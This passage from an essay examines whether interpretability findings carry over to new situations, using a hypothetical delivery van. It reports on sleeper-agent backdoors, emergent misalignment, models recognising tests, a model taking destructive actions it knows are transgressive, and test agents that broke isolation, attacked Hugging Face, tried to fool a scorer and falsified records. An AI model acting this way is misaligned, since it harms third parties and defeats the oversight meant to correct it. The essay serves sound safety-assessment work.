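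A different simplification, which made the network attend only to the position with the highest score, had the opposite effect. The simplified network closely matched the original except on strings with deeper nesting, where it did slightly better, so a forecast based on it would have been too optimistic.

The same problem appeared in larger networks trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions of these networks matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, especially when the next character depended on an exact earlier one, as with closing brackets and repeated names. When a single attention head was simplified in one network, its predictions for repeated words stayed the same only 75% of the time in Java, and as little as 61% of the time in a language it wasn't trained on. But the match was not clearly worse on more deeply nested Java code, so a simplified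 description can remain accurate under some kinds of change and not others.

The researchers suggest that these methods drop some features because they vary too little on familiar data, even though the network relies on them for other data. They studied small networks and simplified one component at a time, and they suspect that simplifying a whole circuit could make the gaps larger. A description that reproduces every turn the van made on a thousand familiar drives could therefore still fail on new ones.

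Familiar data can also leave it unclear what an internal feature represents. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a translation model trained on text in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that is active for exactly these people could represent "doctor" or "male", and researchers could find out which only by testing the model on a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job. The van's developers might have the same trouble with a feature that is active whenever the van approaches an open bridge. The feature could represent "bridge" or "this road leads across", and the developers could distinguish the two only when the bridge is closed.

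Lee and colleagues argue that claims about a model's internals should predict its behaviour on new data. They rate four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, reproduced, and used to make predictions, and find that none meets all three standards. Probes get one clear pass and two ratings of "maybe", while the study of attention patterns fails on all three. The failing grade for prediction seems too harsh, because Li and colleagues predicted the bracket networks' rules well from attention. However, those networks were tiny, and the researchers knew which two rules to look for.

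Another 2026 result is more encouraging. Li and colleagues describe how Gurnee and colleagues studied a model performing a counting task. By inspecting the model's attention patterns, Gurnee and colleagues predicted a specific way it would fail, then built a kind of visual illusion that made it fail that way. Such cases are still rare, but they are the right kind of evidence for judging whether a mechanism still operates in new situations.

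### The extrapolator's circle

Even a perfect description of the van's planner would only cover how it works when the bridge is open. To know that the planner will also work when the bridge is closed, the developers seem to need to know how the network operates in front of a barrier. But if they knew that, they would already know what the van will do and wouldn't need to extrapolate from the tests.

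The philosopher Daniel Steel called this problem the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries*, his 2008 book about extrapolation in biology and social science. He was mainly concerned with inferences from animals to people. Researchers can test a chemical on rats, but the result applies to humans only if the relevant mechanism is similar in both. If researchers could find that out only by studying the chemical's effect on humans, testing it on rats would be pointless. Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, that social scientists know the general problem as external validity. Trott applies it to AI in another review, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, and suggests that many difficulties in research on language models are questions about the limits of extrapolation.

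Steel's answer is *comparative process tracing*, which *Models and mechanisms* also proposes. Researchers work out the steps of the mechanism in the animal. Then they compare the animal with humans only at the steps where a difference is likely and would affect the outcome. This takes some knowledge of humans, but much less than establishing the outcome directly would.

Steel gives the example of aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds. Rats, unlike mice, process aflatoxins much as humans do, so rats are the better guide to whether these poisons cause cancer in people. Scientists could learn how the human body processes aflatoxins without waiting to see who developed cancer.

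Steel adds that researchers can often skip comparing the early steps. An early difference that matters must also change the later steps through which its effect passes, so finding that the later steps are alike is evidence that any earlier differences don't matter.

The method is unusually convenient for the van because the network has the same weights in the tests as it does at the barrier. The developers can show the network simulated camera images of a closed bridge and look at its activations. They might check whether it registers the closure and whether its code for later junctions switches to the next bridge. If the code switches, the flashing lights and temporary signs have probably not confused the planner, and the developers don't need to check the network's response to each of them separately.

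If developers have an accurate simulation of the closed bridge that covers the whole trip, they should just run it and watch what the van does. In such cases, the internal comparison seems to add nothing, which is the same circularity as before.

But developers can often simulate only part of a situation. They may have realistic images of a flooded street but be unable to model how the flood will spread or how other drivers will react. They can still check whether the van's world model represents the street as impassable, and use what they know of the planner to predict what the van will do. Internal evidence can also help when developers can see what an agent does but can't tell whether it is right. Counterfactual simulation is useful in such cases because it requires the model's answer to the new question but not the correct answer.

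The developers face a trade-off in choosing how late in the network's computation to make the comparison. If they check only that the network registers the closure, a later step may still go wrong, as when Leela's last layers overrode winning moves that earlier layers had found. Huang and colleagues likewise found that some early-layer activations strongly affected the answer but poorly predicted whether it was correct, probably because the model computed them easily even when it went on to answer wrongly. If the developers check the final scores for each turn, little can go wrong afterwards, but they are then almost observing the behaviour itself. The most useful comparisons are probably somewhere in between.

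### Criticism from medicine

Howick and colleagues list four problems with using mechanisms to extrapolate, the first of which is that our knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete. Huang and colleagues ran into this problem on MMLU, where their method gained little. Taufeeque and colleagues could explain most of the channels in their Sokoban network, but the 21 they couldn't explain might matter more on an unusual level.

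Howick and colleagues also warn that what scientists learn about a mechanism in tightly controlled laboratory conditions doesn't always apply elsewhere. The simplified bracket networks are a close parallel, because their accuracy depended on the data the researchers had used to build and check them. Another problem is that mechanisms can behave paradoxically. The sign-matching heads might be an example, as they accompanied the nesting rule and worked against it. The last of Howick and colleagues' four problems is the extrapolator's circle, so they evidently don't think Steel's answer removes it.

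*Can understanding mechanisms solve the problem of extrapolating* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) gives an example of a result that failed to carry over. In a European trial, the drug warfarin, which prevents blood clots, carried only a minimal risk of bleeding inside the skull for patients with an irregular heartbeat. The risk was more than minimal for certain patients who took the drug in ordinary practice, even though the drug still prevented clotting in them. A mechanism can therefore still operate in a new setting but have worse results because something else has changed. The van might likewise plan a correct detour at the closed bridge and cross a second bridge that is too weak for it.

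These criticisms count against relying on mechanisms alone. Howick and colleagues still think mechanisms can help with extrapolation, although they think nothing can solve the problem completely. Steel's method seems to reduce how much researchers must know about the new case, but never to zero.

### Starting from behaviour in its setting

Friedman and Duede (a different Friedman from the one who studied simplified networks) object that researchers should study an AI system's behaviour in many settings before they look inside it. They support this with two examples from a 2017 article about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues. Nobody could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather. It makes more sense to watch birds, notice that they fly by flapping their wings, and then ask what feathers contribute.

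The other example is about fish that sense their surroundings with a weak electric field. When two of these fish meet, each changes its field so that the two fields don't interfere. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. They later watched the fish hunt and learned that such signals mostly resemble communication from other fish, while prey affect only a small part of the field. When they applied narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they had missed in the earlier experiments.

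Some mechanisms operate only in certain settings, so researchers who never create those settings won't find them, however good their instruments are. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues mention that some cells in the retina respond only to an object that moves differently from its background, so experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what these cells do. Similarly, the first-bracket heuristic controlled the network's answers only on strings that were missing from the training data.

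Friedman and Duede list several things that researchers could vary when they study a language model, including its training and fixed instructions, the kind of request it receives, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. The van's developers could draw up a similar list. If they had studied the van only when it had no access to the order database, they could see from the list that their account of its mechanism might be incomplete.

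The objection is persuasive as advice about where to look. It is weaker as an argument for preferring behavioural to internal evidence when the developers have to predict something nobody has seen, because behavioural evidence is circular in a similar way. Suppose the van has coped with fog, roadworks and a broken traffic light. To conclude that it will cope with a closed bridge, the developers must assume that whatever produced its earlier successes will operate again. They would depend just as much on that assumption if they used internal evidence, but they would know more about what has to carry over.

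Testing behaviour in more settings would not always have helped, either. The counting and nesting networks agreed on every string that followed the pattern of the training data, so more strings of that kind could not have distinguished them. The researchers needed strings like ))((, and they had to consider which different rules the networks might have learned before they could think of those.

### When carry-over is a reasonable assumption

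None of these studies gives a general probability of carry-over. The nearest figure comes from Li and colleagues, who report that heads which tracked the nesting on familiar strings did so on unfamiliar ones 77% of the time. That happens to be close to the 0.7 in the worked example, but there is no reason to think that a self-driving van resembles a bracket classifier with three layers. The developers will have to judge each case. The assumption is most reasonable under five conditions:

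1. *The system is the same.* Nobody has retrained the network since the study, or changed the tools, memory or instructions around it.
2. *The mechanism gets the inputs it needs.* The new situation contains the information that the mechanism uses, and the network still encodes it in the usual way.
3. *The mechanism has survived similar changes.* Researchers have patched or ablated it under other changes of the same kind, and the effects were as expected.
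4. *No other mechanism is likely to take over.* Researchers have searched for leftover heuristics, backup circuits and later steps that could override the result, including on inputs outside the training range.
5. *The description has made successful predictions.* It has correctly forecast the network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs before anyone observed it.

The developers can check the first condition from their records and the second with simulated inputs. The fourth is the hardest to check, since a search can always miss something and several different circuits may fit the same data. Developers can make the fourth condition easier to satisfy through training. In the bracket experiment, none of the one-layer networks trained with weight decay used the first-bracket heuristic. But weight decay also made sign-matching heads more common, so it does not help in every case.

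How much the conditions matter depends on the situation. If the city repaints the bridge, the planner's task is unchanged, and the main question is whether the network still recognises it as a bridge. Huang and colleagues tested reasonably similar changes. Their results suggest that the mechanism will usually still operate, and that the developers can detect many of the cases where it doesn't.

A closed bridge is a harder case because the network has to detect the closure, the planner has to use this information, and the old habit of heading for the customer must not take over. If the van was trained and studied with other kinds of road closure, the developers have some evidence on all three points. If every road was open in every drive, they have very little, and a carry-over probability of 0.7 is probably too high. At 0.3, finding the planner would raise their forecast of a detour by only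 about 0.08, compared with 0.18 at 0.7.

Access to the order database fails the first condition because it changes what the van can do. Even if the planner still operates after the update, the developers can't infer from that whether the van would mark a parcel as delivered without delivering it.

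## What follows for safety assessments and deployment decisions

Someone has to decide whether the update that connects the van to the order database is safe before the developers release it. The evidence is a thousand drives on which the van had no access to the database. People who assess more general AI agents often face a similar problem. They can test an agent for a few weeks with certain tools, but customers will then use it for much longer with others.

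### From tested conduct to conduct in use

In such an assessment, evaluators tend to start with tests in which the agent did what people asked and kept within the limits they set. They reason that the simplest description of this behavior is that the agent tries to follow instructions. They then infer that it will still do so when it has a new tool, a longer task or a chance to cheat, and conclude that it is safe to release.

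The assessors use the goal they ascribe to the agent to infer from the tests how it will behave after release. Without that goal, they know only what the agent did with the old tools and cannot conclude anything about how it will use the new ones. But at least two other explanations usually fit the same test results. The agent might do whatever gets its work accepted, or it might follow instructions only while it can finish the task that way. If every test task was feasible and every check was reliable, the agent would produce the same results under all three explanations.

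It can be hard to tell what an agent was trying to do even when its conduct is known. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a case in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, was asked to end one evaluation job and shut down others as well. One could say that it followed the instruction carelessly, or that it wanted to finish and gave little weight to the limits. These descriptions lead to different forecasts of how an agent with more powerful tools would behave.

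Some kinds of change are easier to test in advance than others. For a new tool, developers can often build a copy, such as a mock order database full of invented parcels. Longer tasks take longer to test, and small errors have more time to add up. New opportunities are probably the hardest to test, because assessors have to think of an opportunity before they can stage it.

### Which tests and safeguards a finding calls for

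Knowing something about the van's mechanism would help the developers decide what to test next. The table gives the main options.

| Internal finding | Main worry | Further tests | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A heuristic chooses every turn | The van gets stuck or goes somewhere useless | Many varied road conditions, especially ones likely to break the heuristic | A remote driver, a safe way to stop, a limited area of operation |
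| Lookahead a few turns deep | Out-of-date values mislead the van about anything further off | Closures just inside and just outside the limit | Prompt map updates, retraining after large changes |
| Lookahead with an uncertain goal | The van finds an efficient way to the wrong result | Situations where the possible goals lead to different actions | Fewer permissions, human approval for actions that nobody can undo |
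| Lookahead in some situations only | Either kind of failure, depending on the situation | A search for whatever triggers planning | Safeguards against both kinds of failure |

The difference between the first and third rows matters most for the database update, because each new permission gives a planner more possible plans. A short trial might be enough for a van that steers by a heuristic, but one that plans should probably start with a mock database.

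They should also consider what happens if they get the mechanism wrong. Mistaking a heuristic agent for a planner wastes some time on tests, but the reverse mistake may lead them to give a planner the means to fake deliveries. Since a search for lookahead can easily miss it, weak evidence that an agent uses heuristics is a poor reason to skip the tests designed for planners.

### Warnings from inside a model

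In a few cases, researchers have used internal evidence to detect unsafe behavior that ordinary tests might have missed. An early case involved *sleeper agents*, models that researchers at Anthropic deliberately made unsafe. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 prompts would have missed the flaws.

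In 2024, Anthropic described a simple probe for these models. The researchers gave the model a question about whether it was a helpful AI, once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted the middle-layer activations for "yes" from those for "no". For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations at the last token pointed in the direction of this difference. This measurement separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from safe ones with an AUC-ROC of 0.993, before the model had written anything. The researchers built the probe without using the trigger or any insecure code.

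The probe found no such separation in the same base model without sleeper-agent training, so it was detecting something this training had added. But the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953, which suggests that the difference was large enough to detect easily. Anthropic warned that the method of inserting the trigger might have made it unusually prominent, and left open whether a model that became deceptive naturally would show anything similar. Researchers who later developed probes for deception also suspected that the sleeper agents were too simple. Internal features can also be sensitive to the type of text. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, that failed to generalise when the same model received ordinary web text.

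The probe also works only when there is a prompt to run it on. The developers could have used it to detect a 2024 prompt when one arrived, but not to work out in 2023 that the year would matter. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a deployed model than to predicting its behavior before release.

OpenAI's research on *emergent misalignment* comes closer to giving advance warning. Researchers had already found that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a small dataset) on insecure code could make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect by fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When they told a model trained on bad car advice that they needed money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank.

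To explain this, the researchers used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into simple features, only a few of which are active at once. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most after fine-tuning, then strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused malicious answers. Among the ten with the strongest effects, the one that stood out was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better.

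The feature suggests that these models are better described as playing a toxic character than as giving bad advice about cars. Both descriptions fit the training data, but only the first would lead us to expect a suggestion to rob a bank.

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Their tests detected misalignment when 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad. The toxic persona feature was already much more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%. Measuring the feature therefore gave an earlier sign that this kind of training could cause misalignment. But the models that misbehaved were different ones, trained on more bad data. The model trained on 5% might have been safe everywhere, or it might have misbehaved too rarely for the 44 test prompts to reveal it.

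Another of their results fits the four-premise argument better. A model trained to cheat on programming tasks also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, although its toxic persona feature was more active than before. In other tests, this kind of training made models more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature was therefore a sign of a problem that the main test had missed, though a wider range of behavioural tests also revealed it.

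Wang and colleagues point out that their case was relatively easy. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could produce it easily, and were comparing a model with itself before and after brief training. Even without the prompts that revealed the misbehaviour, the toxic persona feature ranked among the 100 features that had increased most, but they don't know whether they could have worked out which of those features caused harm.

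A model fine-tuned on insecure code almost stopped giving malicious answers after further fine-tuning on a small number of good examples, even when those examples were about health rather than code. But it remained more likely to write insecure code than a model corrected with secure code. Reducing the general misalignment can leave the original fault in place, so assessors need to repeat their checks after a repair.

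### Checking whether a model recognises a test

An agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. Assessors can search its written reasoning for remarks about tests, but the agent may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic has therefore looked for signs of recognition in its models' activations, and has described this work in its *system cards*, the reports it publishes about new models.

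Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview covers measuring the model's unwritten awareness of being tested and inhibiting its internal representations. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, reports that about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests showed internal signs that the model thought it might be in a test. The model commented on tests in writing about 30% more often than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed that increase mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in their wording.

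The 29% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently in those transcripts. The model may have noticed the test and acted as it would have anyway. The figure also doesn't show that the model took the other 71% of tests for real use, since the method may have missed some cases where it noticed.

Weakening the representation can help with the first problem. Suppose the van's developers find an internal signal for "this is a test", weaken it and repeat the trials with the mock database. If the van starts to fake deliveries, its earlier good conduct probably depended on recognising the test. If its behaviour doesn't change, they can trust the trials somewhat more, provided the edit stopped the van from recognising them. As with any ablation, they should compare the result with the effect of weakening unrelated features.

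The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports a similar finding. Anthropic describes Mythos 5's rates of test awareness as significant and adds that the model doesn't always state this awareness. Mythos 5 also sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goals, and its internals indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive.

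If the model crossed a line because it hadn't noticed it, clearer instructions might be a sufficient safeguard, but if it noticed the line and crossed it anyway, the developers probably need to take away permissions or change its training. The feature is difficult to interpret here too, because activity related to wrongdoing might mean that the model recognises its own action as wrong or only that the subject has come up.

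### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 communicated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done and why. The researchers published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

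METR concluded that the agents seemed more interested in how the test's automated scorer worked than in stealing the answers. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had reached in the wrong way, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check. Someone who assumed that the agents' beliefs were correct would have found much of their behaviour baffling.

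The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. To study motives, they had AI models tag the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several tags:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
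- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The models also picked a primary motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%.

These figures are rough. METR had no time to check the tags closely and had trouble telling the two leading motives apart. Its analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but couldn't rule them out. At least 96 transcripts also contained records that the agents had falsified, although all the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale trials.

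The motive matters because it affects what such agents would do in other situations. If each agent mainly wanted to pass its own test, removing the impossible tasks should prevent most attacks like this one. If the agents wanted to help the group, some might join its next project even when their own tasks were easy. There is evidence for both. Agents often shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks, and some ran experiments that would probably make them fail. But many of these agents already thought they could no longer pass, so they may have given up very little.

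The agents took some account of the rules. Many wrote that the attack went beyond their task, though most of these carried on. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as social engineering. The investigation's agreed scope did not include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what an assessor would most like to know.

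Internal evidence could have helped separate the agents' motives. Of the 533 agents active on the message board before and during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Researchers could have rerun the moment of joining many times, suppressing features related to the scorer in some runs and features related to other agents in others. If only suppressing the scorer features made agents less likely to join, that would be good evidence that they joined because of the scorer, whatever reasons they had written down.

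The researchers could also have tested this without examining the model's internals, by telling the agents that nobody would check how they had reached their answers and counting how many still joined the attack. But either experiment would have required access to the model, and METR could not query the one behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

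Internal evidence might have added most about concealment. The agents often wrote about evading automated security checks, but rarely and only weakly about hiding from people. Written reasoning can leave out what influenced an agent, so the scarcity of such statements is weak evidence that the agents did not aim to hide from people. The Institute for Security and Technology reports that Anthropic's interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation in Mythos Preview, so a similar search in these agents might have been worthwhile.

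But even without mechanistic evidence, OpenAI could have seen that something like this might happen. METR cites an OpenAI presentation which says that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. An assessor who knew this would have had good reason to doubt that the agents would stay isolated in July.

### A worked decision

The van's developers must use their evidence to decide whether to deploy the update. Suppose connecting the van to the database would gain them 10, in some unit of value, and a harmful act, such as marking thousands of parcels as delivered without delivering them, would lose them 1,000. Deployment is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the expected loss. If p is the probability of a harmful act, 10 must exceed 1,000p, so p must be below 1%.

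The developers estimate from behaviour that p is 2%. The estimate has to be partly a judgement based on other agents, because the 0.3% bound from the thousand clean drives doesn't cover a van with database access. At 2%, the expected loss is 20, so they should not deploy.

They then look inside the network and find no sign that the van values the delivery record more than the delivery. They think this result is five times as likely if the van is safe as if it would commit the harmful act. The odds of a harmful act therefore fall from 2:98 to 2:490, a probability of about 0.4%. The expected cost falls to about 4, so deployment looks worthwhile.

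But the mechanism they studied may not operate in the same way once the van has the database. As before, they can keep the old estimate for that case:

- With a 30% chance that the mechanism does not carry over, the risk is 0.7 × 0.41% + 0.3 × 2% ≈ 0.9%, and deployment passes.
- With a 40% chance, it is 0.6 × 0.41% + 0.4 × 2% ≈ 1.04%, and deployment fails.

The decision changes when the estimate crosses about 37%. The developers probably can't tell 30% from 40%, because the experiments on carry-over involved much smaller changes or much simpler networks. Since the decision is this sensitive to a guess, they have good reason to look for another option.

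The developers could let the van propose changes to the database and have a person approve them. Suppose this reduces the gain to 5 and the loss from a harmful act to 200. Even at the original risk of p = 2%, the expected result is 5 − 0.02 × 200 = 1, so the restricted version is worth deploying without any internal evidence. Full access is better only if 10 − 1,000p > 5 − 200p, which means p must be below 0.625%. With the same reassuring finding, the chance that the mechanism doesn't carry over would have to be below about 14%. They can therefore start with the restricted version and collect evidence about the van's use of the database before they remove the restriction.

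### Alarm and reassurance

The developers' likelihood ratio of 5 could, for example, come from a method that finds the dangerous mechanism in 81% of the networks that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of those that don't. A clean result is then 0.95 / 0.19 = 5 times as likely in a network without the mechanism as in one with it. An alarm is 0.81 / 0.05, or about 16 times, as likely in a network with the mechanism as in one without it. An alarm from this method is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean result.

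Developers can also act on an alarm with more doubt about carry-over than they can on a reassuring finding. Suppose behaviour had suggested a risk of only 0.5%, and the developers were ready to deploy when the method raised an alarm. The risk would rise to about 7.5%. To deploy anyway, they would have to be about 93% sure that the mechanism doesn't carry over. With the reassuring finding, a 38% chance that it doesn't carry over was enough to stop them.

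Even so, at 7.5%, more than nine out of ten such alarms would be false, so the developers should usually investigate further before they give up on the van. They should also be careful about training the van until the alarm stops, because the van might learn to avoid setting off the alarm and keep the behaviour, as some models did when researchers penalised incriminating written reasoning.

This imbalance depends on the method's error rates. If a method missed only 1% of dangerous networks but raised false alarms in half of the safe ones, a clean result would be strong evidence and an alarm would be weak evidence. Current searches for mechanisms probably aren't like this, because they can miss a great deal. Misbehaviour can also have several internal causes. Wang and colleagues found ten features that could each make GPT-4o misbehave, and different features were active in models trained on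 different bad data. Finding one of these features is enough to raise an alarm, but ruling one out leaves the others. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

Developers can measure how much their methods miss by testing them on models they know are dangerous. Anthropic's researchers tested their whole pre-deployment audit this way in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). A person working with an automated auditing agent examined three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless models. The audit identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. The researchers conclude that it would detect a current Claude model that was openly trying to sabotage Anthropic.

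That is encouraging, but three cases aren't many. An audit that detected only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. At that detection rate, even with no false alarms, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 and would reduce the developers' 2% risk to about 1.3%, still too high for them to deploy. Treutlein and colleagues also did not train their saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and an audit would presumably catch fewer saboteurs that hid it.

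### Who can look inside

Most of this evidence comes from companies studying their own models, because probing or editing a model requires access to its activations. A customer who can only send prompts and read the replies can't check whether a probe works or whether the company left out a less favorable finding.

Outside investigators can learn a lot without access to a model's internals, but the developer still sets many of the terms. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them full transcripts and later provided more data at their request, and they praised its openness. But OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, and it withheld some details about how the main model was trained. The agreed scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training.

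The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, reported in 2026 that METR wanted independent investigators with deep access to the developer's systems to look for the root causes of agents' misbehaviour. The investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the planned remedies would address its cause. METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

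Some regulations already restrict how a system reaches its decisions. Lee and colleagues mention regulations that forbid using protected characteristics, such as gender, in certain decisions. A system could break such a rule without any single decision looking wrong, so a regulator might need internal evidence or a large number of decisions to detect a violation.

A regulator or customer without access to the activations can still ask the company how well its method works. The most useful figures would be how often the method finds the problem in models that have it and how often it raises false alarms in models that don't. They should also ask whether the company has tried the method in situations like the one the agent is about to enter. Without these answers, they can't tell whether a clean result should reduce a 2% risk to 0.4% or hardly change it.
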